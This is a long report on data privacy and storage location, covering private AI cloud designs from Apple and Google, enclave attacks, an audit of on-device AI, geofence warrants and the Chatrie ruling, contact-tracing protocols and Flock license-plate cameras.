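Two mechanisms support the last step. The server encrypts its storage with a random key that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable after a restart. It also regularly recycles the memory used to process requests, in case the software failed to delete something.

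Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a server, including remote login, debuggers and general-purpose logs. Only measurements that Apple defined and reviewed in advance can leave the machine. These restrictions also apply during emergencies, because leaks are likely then. In Apple's example, an administrator who backs up a failing server during an outage can copy users' data by accident.

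Outsiders can check the promise using a public log, where Apple records a cryptographic fingerprint of every release and cannot remove an entry without detection. Apple also publishes the software itself, but may do so up to 90 days after the entry, so a bad release could run for weeks before an outsider could read it. The log deters Apple from cheating because the evidence would be permanent, but it doesn't prevent cheating.

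Apple's design allows for a skilled attacker who gets physical access to a server, and tries to ensure that this attacker cannot choose a victim. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for 10 of them. (Both numbers are invented.) Someone who controls one server can then read at most about one request in 1,000. For a person who sends *n* requests, the chance that at least one is exposed is at most

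$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}.$$

At three requests a day, the chance that a compromised server handles at least one of a user's requests reaches about 67% after a year. The scheme still stops the attacker from choosing to read one politician's requests, or from collecting more than a small fraction of anyone's. Removing identifiers from requests protects people less than it seems to, since they often include their own names, addresses and appointments in what they ask.

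Apple could undo the arrangement, because it both signs the server software and writes the phone software that checks the servers. Chung and Badhe exclude from their analysis a phone maker that deliberately steals data, since such a company could read the files directly on the phone and wouldn't need the cloud. That is reasonable for anyone who already trusts Apple with the phone. The log adds protection against a later change of policy, a careless engineer or a secret order to alter the servers, since none of these could take effect without leaving a record.

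### What outsiders found

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the design when Apple announced it. Its *PCC* (2024) called the design far better than many existing ones, but pointed out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only while it uses the servers solely to answer requests. If Apple ever used them to train models, the models would retain some information from the data.

Ernst & Young examined how Apple set up the servers during the year to 30 April 2026. Its opinion accompanies Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). Chung and Badhe stress that the examination covers only how the servers are set up, not how the AI service behaves.

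Apple also released a simulated server for researchers and extended its bug bounty to the system, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher using Apple's public tools found a flaw in the software that prepares servers at start-up. The flaw undermined the privacy guarantees, and Apple paid $150,000 for the report. Attestation does not protect against bugs in the approved software itself. An ordinary cloud service might have had the same flaw, but outsiders would have had no copy of the software to examine.

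### Apple's system on Google's machines

Until 2026 Apple designed the chips, owned the machines and ran the buildings. On 8 June 2026 it announced that new, more demanding features would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors. The models build on Google's Gemini technology, and the one behind the new Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026). Apple also still runs its own servers.

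Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the 2024 requirements and changes the means of meeting them. Nvidia's and Intel's processors provide the protected areas in which the model runs, and Google's Titan security chip helps to verify the machines. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices will send data only to software it has signed. The company adds three safeguards because it no longer controls the hardware:

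- It keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, so that nobody can slip in another.
- For components that could leak user data if compromised, at least two independent manufacturers' hardware must vouch for the software.
- It treats all the software on the machine as something to publish and lock down, including the layers outside the protected area, because it doesn't rely on the chip makers' isolation alone.

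Google Cloud (2026) describes the platform as a joint effort with Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Its engineers built part of the underlying software with Apple as open source.

Users of these features used to have to trust Apple, plus a relay company to hide their address. They now also have to trust Intel and Nvidia to have designed chips without serious flaws, and Google to guard the buildings. Requiring two manufacturers to vouch for the software reduces how much users must trust each one, because a forged signature from one is not enough. But if one of the signatures comes from Google's own chip, only the other protects users from Google. Two signatures also do not help if the flaw is in the processor that holds the decrypted request.

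Apple also said it would phase in the protections over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them. However, Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reported in July that iPhones now ask permission before a feature sends data to Google Cloud. That gives people a choice about the new recipient, although few can judge how much assurance the two signatures provide.

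### Google's private cloud, and its new memory

Google launched its own system in November 2025 with a similar structure. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes encrypted connections to attested servers, relays run by third parties, anonymous tokens and no administrator access even in an emergency. The main difference at launch was how much outsiders could check:

| | Apple's own servers | Apple's system on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute |
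|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the main processors | Apple | Intel and Nvidia | AMD and Google |
| Who guards the machines | Apple | Google | Google |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple | Google |
| What outsiders can inspect | The software of every release, and a simulated server | Apple promises the software and access to live servers in a research mode | At launch, fingerprints of the software and a summary of an outside audit |

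An outsider can use a fingerprint to confirm that a program has not changed, but not to learn what it does. At launch, Google's servers also checked one another against reference values that Google held internally, and Google listed outside inspection of that process as future work. By September 2026 it had published new audit results and a tamper-proof record of its server software, and devices will be able to check that software before sending data, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026).

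Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) also announced a larger change, a lasting memory store for each user. Private AI Compute had erased everything at the end of each task, so an assistant could not continue a conversation from a phone on a laptop. Google will keep the store encrypted on its servers, and the keys will stay only on the user's devices. When the assistant needs the memory, the device connects to a secure enclave, which decrypts the store, answers, saves anything new and encrypts the store again.

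Apple has made a smaller move in the same direction. For tasks with several steps, its servers can hold an encrypted record of the work so far. Chung and Badhe say the servers cannot read this record between steps without keys from the user's device.

Neither company can read these stores if the designs work. But an encrypted memory is only as safe as its keys, and the enclave has to decrypt it every time the assistant uses it, so a flaw could expose months of context instead of a single request. Once a server has deleted a request, no later flaw, stolen phone or court order can recover it.

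### When the enclave itself fails

Both clouds depend on the claim that a machine's owner cannot see inside part of it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around this protection. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others require tampering with the hardware.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, is one of the hardware attacks. Using a cheap device attached to a server's memory, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations on current Intel processors. With such a key, a compromised machine could pass as a genuine one. On AMD processors, they recovered cryptographic keys from software running in a protected virtual machine, AMD's form of enclave, but not the attestation keys. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their enclaves can withstand people with physical access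 to the machine.

That is a fair description of the products, but it leaves physical protection to whoever guards the building, which for a private cloud is the operator or its landlord. Apple scans components for its own servers before sealing them, and has an outside observer monitor the checks. Google cites the layered security of its data centres. An enclave is therefore good at stopping a curious employee with a remote login or a hacker on another continent, but much weaker against the organisation that owns the machine, if that organisation as a whole decides to break in.

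Flaws can also turn up outside the enclave. The security company NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute between April and September 2025 and found that timing in the relay that hides users' addresses could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the risk low because the traffic of many simultaneous users obscures any one person's, The Hacker News (2025) reported. That is plausible for a busy service, but the protection would be weaker when fewer people are using it.

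### An audit of "local"

Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, think processing data on the device settles much less about privacy than companies often claim. They audited four systems: Apple's on-device models, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's AICore with Gemini Nano, and Microsoft Recall. Recall is a Windows feature that takes regular snapshots of the screen, extracts the text and lets the user search it. Microsoft redesigned it in 2024, changing how users opt in, how Windows isolates the data and who can open it. The snapshots and their analysis stay on the computer.

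The auditors first fix the edges of what they are judging. A score for one component cannot stand for a whole product, since the app that calls a model may keep its own copy of everything. They then look for six kinds of failure:

- An assistant reaches data that its task does not need.
- Information from one part of life shapes another.
- The model infers something sensitive that no document stated.
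- Data or conclusions outlast the task.
- The assistant takes an action that discloses something.
- An update widens access after a review has approved the system.

They score each system from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. A 0 requires positive evidence that a protection is missing, a 1 means a broad policy or coarse limit, a 2 means a design specific to the feature, and a 3 means enforcement verified by tests. If the documents don't settle a point, the score is "undetermined".

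| System | Limits on data used | Keeping contexts apart | Memory and deletion | Tools and outside transfers | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

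Recall and Apple's cloud have identical scores, although Recall keeps a searchable history of the screen and Apple's cloud deletes each request. Recall scores 2 for memory because Microsoft documents what it stores and for how long, and Apple's cloud scores 2 because Apple specifies that it keeps nothing. Chung and Badhe warn that the scores are a lossy summary, and the table should not be read as a ranking.

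The evidence is also thin. Chung and Badhe worked only from public documents and ran no tests, so a score of 3 was practically unattainable. The four systems scored did not include Google's Private AI Compute. As a check, one author and a colleague separately scored the same 20 cells and agreed on 19, but 12 of those cells belong to dimensions where every system got the same result. They disagreed about accountability for Google's AICore, which the author scored 1 and the colleague left undetermined. The final table uses the colleague's answer.

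Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that where a computation happens does not decide whether that use of the information is justified. Suppose somebody asks an assistant on their laptop to prepare for a work meeting. It reads the calendar, the meeting folder and some work messages, as the person wanted. It also reads their personal mail, finds a mention of medical leave, and includes it in a draft message to a colleague. The harm occurred before anybody sent the draft, even though the model ran entirely on the laptop. In Nissenbaum's terms, the information moved from one setting into another with different norms, and both settings were on the same machine. Assistants that act for their users make this problem much larger, and a later section deals with them.

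Local storage also offers no protection against someone who can open the device. Chung and Badhe mention abuse survivors who share a computer, employees whose company manages their laptop, and journalists, clinicians and lawyers who could be forced to hand over a local index. For a person whose partner knows the password, a searchable history of everything on the screen is worse than the same history on a remote server. Keeping data on the device, as Google has also done with location records, means that an attacker would target the owner instead of the company.

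Deletion is also complicated because a Recall snapshot produces extracted text, an index entry and sometimes a summary. Removing the picture helps little if the text survives. Chung and Badhe propose planting a marked note and later checking every place where a trace could remain, but they have not run this test on any of the four systems.

### Does privacy technology license more collection?

*You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) raises the more basic objection that privacy-preserving AI has allowed companies to extract more data, and new kinds of it, while complying with the law. Data protection rules are strictest for data that identifies people. A company that can argue its data no longer identifies anyone escapes many of those rules, which gives it a reason to build systems that fall just outside them.

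One example from Yew and colleagues is a deal between Google and Mastercard that used a cryptographic method to let companies compute on their combined data without showing it to each other. Such methods can match one company's record of who saw an advert with another's record of who bought the product. The privacy technique made it possible to join data that had been kept separate. Yew and colleagues add that training a model on users' own devices can blur who is legally responsible for the processing. Their objections assume that the techniques work exactly as promised, so a more secure enclave would not resolve them.

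Google's explanations fit the argument. It said it built the Android sandbox to enable features that use continuous data from the microphone, camera and screen. In its 2025 description of Private AI Compute, it listed audio, end-to-end encrypted messages and screen content as data that systems had historically processed on the device and that the new cloud can now handle. Defenders of private clouds can reply that people want these features and that the data would otherwise go to ordinary servers. That reply is good for a question somebody would have typed into a chatbot anyway, but weak for encrypted messages and screen content, which by Google's account would otherwise have stayed on the phone.

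Yew and colleagues do not reject the techniques themselves. Researchers in Boston have used one of them since 2013 to measure pay gaps by race and gender without any employer revealing its payroll, and another project studied working conditions across 54 museums. In both, the people involved knew in advance which data the researchers would use and exactly what they would compute. Screen attention meets that condition, since it does one thing and the owner has to turn it on, but a general assistant with a lasting memory does not, because nobody can list in advance what it will infer. The objection is therefore strongest against the newest systems, and a better boundary doesn't weaken it, because somebody still has to decide whether to collect the data at all.

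### Scanning on the device

A local model can also work against the phone's owner. In August 2021 Apple proposed searching iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's storage service, the phone would compute the photo's fingerprint and compare it with a list built from the databases of child-safety organisations. Apple would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then review those images and report the account if the matches were real. Apple offered this as the private alternative to searching everyone's photos on its servers.

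The threshold dealt well with accidental false matches. Suppose the matcher wrongly flags one photo in a million and its errors are independent. Someone with a million photos should then expect one false match, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in 10³². But this calculation doesn't account for changes to the list. If somebody adds other pictures to it, the system finds those just as reliably.

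In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers made the critics' main argument, that scanning on the device puts a search tool inside everyone's phone. They argued that a government could demand that the tool search for other material, such as political content. The phone's owner could not tell that the targets had changed, because a fingerprint does not reveal which picture it came from.

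Apple replied that it would refuse such demands. It said it would also include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and would send the same list to every phone. The two-organisation rule would make it hard for one country to add fingerprints secretly. The promise to refuse is weaker, because a government could change the law once the scanner was already on people's phones.

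An update can repurpose any local model, including the face detector in Screen attention. Android's sandbox returns a caption or a lit screen to the owner, so a government that wanted the detector to look for particular faces would also have to create a way to send the results out of the sandbox. Apple's scanner needed such a channel because its purpose was to tell Apple what it had found. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The following year, one of its executives gave much the same reason as the critics, that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

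## Location records: central storage against storage on the phone

Google's private cloud takes in kinds of data that used to stay on the phone, but the company did the opposite with location records. For years its servers held a detailed record of where hundreds of millions of people had been. Police discovered that they could use this database, built as a personal travel diary, to find out who had been near a crime. By July 2025 Google had deleted the record or moved it to people's own phones.

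### How a travel diary became a search tool

Google's Location History let people see where they had gone on a given day. They could find the name of a restaurant from a fortnight before or check how far they had walked, and they could correct or delete any entry. Once switched on, it ran all the time, even with no Google app open. The phone worked out its position from GPS, mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, and reported it about every two minutes. Location History could place someone to within about 20 metres and estimate their elevation, which can distinguish a doctor's office from a flat several floors up in the same building.

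Google kept all of this in one database, Sensorvault. *Beyond Geofence Warrants* (Resch, Criminal Legal News, 2026) reports that it held data on about 592 million accounts in October 2018, a third of all Google users. The feature was off by default, but Google prompted people to turn it on when they opened an account, set up a phone or started using certain apps. Some Android users were told that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google employees described turning it off as "difficult enough that people won't figure it out".

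An ordinary search warrant starts with a suspect. A geofence warrant starts with a place and a time, and requires a company to list the phones that were there. Google received its first in 2016. As more arrived, it worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement officials, which the police used after a robbery in Midlothian, Virginia, on 20 May 2019. A man had taken $195,000 from a credit union at gunpoint. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but nearly four weeks later the police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant for a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the building. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) sets out what followed:

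1. Google searched for every account with a record inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., half an hour either side of the robbery. It gave the police the locations of 19 users, without names.
2. The officers picked nine of the 19. Google supplied two hours of movements for each, outside the circle as well as inside it, still without names.
3. The officers picked three of the nine, and Google handed over their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

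One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Prosecutors' evidence later included a gun, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and a confession.

Under the procedure, Google searched the database, and the police had no direct access to it. Its weakness was that, after the first step, the police and Google decided without a judge what data the police would receive. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the officers first asked for further data on all 19 people and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Withholding names also gave people limited protection, because a track that ends at somebody's front door nearly identifies them. For three of the nine people, the two-hour tracks showed trips to and from homes, a school and a hospital. Google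 later had to give data about the bystanders to Chatrie's defence as well.

Police sent Google 982 of these warrants in 2018, but the yearly total rose to 8,396 a year later and to 11,554 the year after that, according to Techdirt's *Google Report Shows 'Reverse Warrants' Are Swiftly Becoming Law Enforcement's Go-To Investigative* (2021). Federal agencies sent only 4% of them. The Markup reported in *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021) that by 2021 they made up more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Police used them to investigate robberies and killings, but also stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows.

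The method also produced errors. Police in Arizona arrested Jorge Molina, a 23-year-old warehouse worker, for murder after a geofence warrant placed his Google account near a shooting. His mother's former boyfriend had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still logged in to the account. Molina spent six days in jail, and Resch reports that he lost his job and his car because of the arrest. The location data may have been accurate, but police wrongly inferred from the account's location that Molina had been there.

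### Google's objections

In 2022 the trial court in Chatrie's case became the first federal court to hold a geofence warrant unconstitutional. Google then began to contest warrants it thought too broad. In its March 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, Google says it has objected to more than 3,000 since 2022. It typically wrote to the police, explained the problem and refused to comply with the warrant as written. In over 2,500 cases the police never answered. In most of the others the police narrowed or dropped the request, and in the rest Google went to court.

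The examples in the brief show how large a circle, or a set of them, could get:

| Place | Area and time | Who was inside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2.5 square miles, two and a half days in total | Thousands of users | Government withdrew the warrant |
| Albuquerque, New Mexico | Seven areas covering 489 acres, for one to three hours each | Over 3,000 users, including more than 1,000 people at a funeral service | Government withdrew the warrant |
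| Vail and Aspen, Colorado | 25 square miles, two to three hours | Hundreds of homes, nearly 80 hotels and at least two hospitals | Court quashed the warrant |

In Albuquerque the main suspect was not even in the data, because he had never turned Location History on.

Google chose these cases to make its point, so they aren't a fair sample. If warrants had kept arriving at the 2020 rate, Google would have objected to very roughly one in ten. Still, the police abandoned more than 2,500 requests after receiving a letter, which suggests that they had not needed the data badly or had not expected anybody to check. Magistrates were supposed to do the checking but had already signed these warrants, so until 2025 the check depended on a company's willingness to pay lawyers.

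### Moving the records to the phone

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History, now called Timeline, on each user's phone. It cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three. Users could keep a cloud copy, encrypted so that Google could not read it. Google told the Court that since July 2025 it has deleted or moved all the records it used to hold, and that it cannot search the new ones for the police.

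According to the US government, Google may still hold data that it set aside for particular warrants or preservation requests it received before the change.

Welty notes in *Recent Developments Concerning Geofence Warrants* that only Google knows whether it moved location records onto phones to protect its users or to avoid the work of answering warrants. The motive matters to anyone relying on the change, because a company that moved the data to save on legal costs could move it back if it found a profitable use for a central database. That would take only a software update and new terms of service.

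### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026, eleven months after the data had gone. It held by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution when they obtained Chatrie's records. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches, which in most criminal investigations means the police need a warrant that rests on probable cause and describes precisely what they may look at.

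The ruling built on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's cell-tower records was a search. The government argued that Chatrie's case was different.

It argued that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that one visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can reveal a great deal. She also argued that a short window hardly limits the police when they can choose it afterwards from a complete record. This second reply matters most for separation because, on Kagan's view, the danger comes from the government's ability to query a store of everybody's movements, and keeping any one answer small does little to reduce it. Google searched its whole database to return the 19 rows at the first step, or about one account in 31 million on the 2018 figure.

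The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. Under the American third-party doctrine, people generally can't object when the police obtain information that they voluntarily gave to a business, such as a bank. This argument had some force, because about two-thirds of Google's users did not use Location History. The majority answered that Google's prompts did not tell people how often or how precisely it would record their location, and that almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in. If opting in gave up legal protection, emails and photos stored online would lose it too.

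Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it through property law, since users could edit, export and delete their records, like a diary left in someone else's care. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, comparing Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a client's trips with the client's permission. He argued that, at least until the late 19th century, the client would have had no Fourth Amendment ground to object if a grand jury demanded the agency's files.

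The Court left several questions open:

- It did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid at any of its three steps. That went back to the appeals court. Jackson would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional.
- It did not decide whether any geofence warrant can be valid. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had ruled in 2024 that none can, because the search begins with everybody in the database and no suspect.
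- It did not decide whether the evidence against Chatrie should go. American courts usually admit evidence if officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later turns out to be defective. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects that exception to defeat him.

### A right to refuse and an inability to answer

The ruling and the move to the phone protect people in different ways. After *Chatrie*, a police officer who wants location records from a company normally has to persuade a magistrate to issue a warrant. If the magistrate agrees, the company hands over the records, and if the magistrate was wrong, the defendant may still have no remedy. The Fifth Circuit, for instance, called geofence warrants unconstitutional in every case but still allowed the evidence. Because Timeline data is stored on the phone, a warrant served on Google for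 it produces nothing, even when the police have good reasons, as in a kidnapping.

The legal protection reaches much further than Google's change, which affected only one product. Apps for taxis, weather, fitness and fast food also record where their users are. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice covers precise location and sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep it. The police would now normally need a warrant for those records. The Court's reasoning applies to every company that stores its users' location records centrally, although Alito complained that the Court had ruled on an obsolete technique.

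Where the file is stored made no difference to the Court's reasoning. Kagan noted that users hardly notice whether their data is on the phone or in the cloud, and the majority protected it in the cloud as the user's own. Storage location does matter to the police, because they can search a central database for everyone whose phone was recorded at a place, including people they had no reason to suspect. They can no longer do this when the records are kept only on each phone. If they already suspect someone, they can still get a warrant for that person's phone, unlock it if they can, and read the Timeline.

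### Which records remain

Google says in one part of its brief that it can no longer respond to geofence warrants "based on Location History data", and in another that it cannot respond to geofence warrants, without that qualification. The narrower statement is safer to rely on, because the brief is about Location History and does not list the other location data that Google collects.

Google's Web & App Activity setting, which is separate from Location History, can also save a location alongside searches and other activity, and internet addresses give a rough position for almost any online service. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay $391.5 million to 40 American states, whose attorneys general said it had misled people into thinking that turning off Location History stopped the tracking. Because both kinds of record depend on someone using a service, they are patchier than a reading every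 two minutes and would work much less well for a geofence. They may still be enough to place a particular account in a particular town.

### What the police use instead

The obvious substitute for Google's database is the tower dump, an older method in which the police ask mobile networks for every phone that connected to certain masts during a certain period. Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional* describes tower dumps as common among both state and federal investigators.

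A tower dump is worse than a geofence warrant in that it sweeps in many more people. The mast records in *Carpenter* placed a phone within a sector of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Even the smallest sector is more than four times the area of the circle around the credit union in Midlothian, and the largest is almost 150 times. A dump also covers people who never opted in, because a phone has to contact a mast to work. So the move to storing location records on the phone may have pushed some investigations towards a method that exposes many more people, though it reveals less about each person's movements.

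Some courts have begun to reject tower dumps. In early 2025 a federal magistrate judge in Mississippi refused four FBI applications for them. The FBI had seven possible suspects and had tried to narrow the request to phones that appeared more than once, but the magistrate still described this as asking for "an entire haystack because it may contain a needle". On 5 August 2026 a district judge, Carlton Reeves, upheld the refusal. Techdirt's *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests that the Fifth Circuit's ruling against geofence warrants probably led the FBI to return to tower dumps, the older method. A federal court in Nevada also ruled against tower dumps in 2025. Neither decision binds courts in the rest of the country, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

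Resch is more worried about data the police can buy. Many apps pass location data to advertising companies. Federal agencies have bought this data from brokers and, without a warrant, searched it much as they would have searched Google's. Chatrie's case concerned records the police compelled a company to hand over, so it does not settle whether the same rule applies to data they buy. Resch also lists warrants for everyone who typed a certain search term, and searches of what people have asked AI chatbots. Police can also look up number plates in shared camera databases, which the next section covers.

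### What investigators and users lost

It is hard to say how many crimes will go unsolved. The Supreme Court acknowledged some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work. They did work sometimes, and they mattered most in cases like the one in Midlothian, where a stranger committed a violent crime and police had no other lead. The FBI also used one after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the first list contained more than 5,000 devices. A fair assessment has to count cases like these against storage on the phone. But police solved robberies before 2016, a search in Albuquerque covered thousands of people and missed the suspect, and the warrants that officers dropped without a reply were presumably not the ones they needed most.

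The change also had disadvantages for users. Google set each account holder a deadline to choose new settings, and people who missed it could lose years of history. Timeline stopped working in web browsers, and each phone now keeps its own version. In March 2025 a technical fault erased some users' Timelines. Those who had turned on encrypted backup could restore their data, but the others could not, because Google no longer had a copy. The lack of a copy is also what prevents Google from answering a geofence warrant, so this protection carries a risk of data loss unless the user makes a backup that only the user can open.

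### Singapore's contact tracing and the police

Governments faced the same choice between central and local storage in spring 2020, when they wanted to use phones to record who had been near whom and warn people exposed to Covid-19. Both main designs used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and neither needed to record anyone's location. The designs differed in who could identify the people whose contacts were recorded.

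Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, on 20 March 2020. It used a protocol called BlueTrace:

1. A user registers a phone number, and the health ministry's server assigns a random user number to it.
2. The server encrypts that user number, together with a start and an expiry time, under a secret key that only the authorities hold. The result is a temporary code, valid for about 15 minutes. The phone downloads a supply of these codes in advance.
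3. Phones that come close to each other swap their current codes and note the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. Each phone keeps its own log for 25 days.
4. If a user tests positive, the ministry asks for the log. The server decrypts the codes and recovers the phone numbers, and contact tracers call the people who were near enough for long enough.

This design kept the log on the phone until the user fell ill, which made it much more private than tracking everyone's position on a server. A stranger who recorded the codes could learn nothing from them. But the ministry could turn any log it received into a list of names, and anyone with the necessary legal power could force it to do so.

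Ministers had assured the public that the data was only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations, under the same power that covered any other data. By then about 78% of residents were using the app or a Bluetooth token that did the same job. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, said he had not had the criminal procedure code in mind when he gave the assurance. The police had already sought the data in one murder case, apparently without getting anything useful.

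That explanation is believable, and it makes the case more instructive. Nobody had to deliberately break a promise or change any software. The police power came from an older law that overrode the purpose rule, and the people who wrote the rule had overlooked that law. The power applied as soon as the government had built a system that could show who had met whom.

Parliament responded in February 2021 with a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. Misusing the data became punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars. The government also had to delete the data once it was no longer needed for the pandemic. The law was an improvement in that it restricted a power that had been unlimited, but it also made official a use that the public had been told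 would never happen. When Singapore shut the system down in early 2023, the government announced that it had deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case.

### Apple and Google's exposure notification

Apple and Google announced a joint system in April 2020 and released it that May. Health authorities wrote the apps, and the two companies' operating systems did the Bluetooth work. In this design the phone makes its own codes. Each day *d* it generates a random 16-byte key *T*, derives a second key *K* from it, and uses *K* to encrypt the number *t* of the current ten-minute interval:

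$$K_d = \mathrm{HKDF}(T_d), \qquad P_{d,t} = \mathrm{AES}_{K_d}(t).$$

HKDF is a standard way of deriving one key from another, and AES is a standard cipher. (The real protocol first pads *t* with some fixed text.) The phone broadcasts the code *P* and changes it every 10 to 20 minutes. Anyone who has a day's key can easily compute all 144 of that day's codes, but it is practically impossible for someone who has only heard the codes to recover the key, or even to tell that two codes came from the same phone.

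Other phones receive the codes and store them for 14 days. A user who tests positive gets a verification code from the health authority and can choose to upload the last 14 daily keys. Every phone in the system regularly downloads all the uploaded keys, regenerates the codes from them, and compares these with the codes it has received. If enough codes match, over a long enough time and at a strong enough signal, the phone warns its owner.

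The amount of data is small. Fourteen keys take up 224 bytes and produce 2,016 codes. If 10,000 people a day upload their keys, every phone downloads a little over 2 megabytes and checks about 20 million codes, which a phone can easily do overnight.

| | TraceTogether | Apple and Google's system |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the codes | The health ministry's server | Each phone |
| What an infected person uploads | The codes of people they were near | Their own daily keys |
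| Where the matching happens | On the ministry's server | On every user's phone |
| What the authority learns about contacts | Their phone numbers | Nothing, unless they come forward |

Under the second design, police who demanded the server's contents would get a list of random keys from people who had tested positive. The list would not show whom those people had met, because no server held that information.

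The decentralised design, which stores records on the phone, exposes infected people to a different observer. Once their keys are public, anyone who has been recording Bluetooth codes around a town can link all the codes that one patient broadcast in a day. A shopkeeper with a receiver and a camera could perhaps work out which customer had been ill. In 2020 the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay used this argument against treating the decentralised design as simply the more private one. He was right, but the attack needs equipment in the right places and reveals one infection, while a court order to a central server could reveal a whole circle of contacts. In 2021 the security company AppCensus also found a weakness in the phone itself. Android was writing the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google had to fix it.

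### What the health authorities gave up

Contact tracers normally call people, ask about symptoms, explain how to isolate and check that they are managing. Under Apple and Google's design, they did not know whom to call. They also could not tell if ten warnings came from one restaurant, trace an infection back to its source, or check whether people who received a warning stayed at home. The companies did not let health authorities collect location through apps that used the system.

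Some of this mattered less than it first appeared, because anonymous daily totals were enough to show that the app in England and Wales was worth having. The app used the system from September 2020. From its totals, Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had sent about 1.7 million warnings by the end of 2020 and had prevented roughly 284,000 infections by one method and 594,000 by another. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and they differ partly because the design let nobody follow the people who received a warning to see how many fell ill.

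Britain had first tested a central system on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. The app detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones, because Apple restricted Bluetooth use by apps that were not open on the screen. Apple and Google lifted such restrictions only for apps that used the two companies' design, and the government gave up its version in June. Singapore had the same trouble with iPhones, which was one reason it handed out tokens.

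The two companies also enforced the boundary later. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of the venues they had checked in to. The health authority wanted the list so that it could warn other visitors, and users could have refused, but Apple and Google held that the update broke their ban on collecting location. The ban held even against a government with a reasonable purpose during an emergency, and two unelected companies made the decision.

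## Police camera networks: one platform for collection and analysis

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, collects vehicle locations with its cameras and lets thousands of police agencies search them. The cameras, database and search tools form a single product, so an officer with a login can enter a number plate and see within seconds where the car has recently been, usually without a warrant.

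### One login between the question and the record

Each Flock camera photographs every car that passes. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, software notes the plate, colour, make, model and other distinguishing features, and the system uploads them with the time and place to a searchable database. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that the network has more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion scans a month. That is about 5,500 scans a day per camera, and the police suspect almost none of the drivers of wrongdoing.

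Police departments lease the cameras for about $3,000 each a year and own the data. Each department decides which officers get logins and whether to share its data with other agencies, including those in other states. Officers can search for a specific plate or for any vehicle matching a description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. They can also put a plate on a "hot list" and receive an alert whenever a camera reads it. EFF found that agencies commonly searched thousands of networks nationwide without any reason to think the car had left the area.

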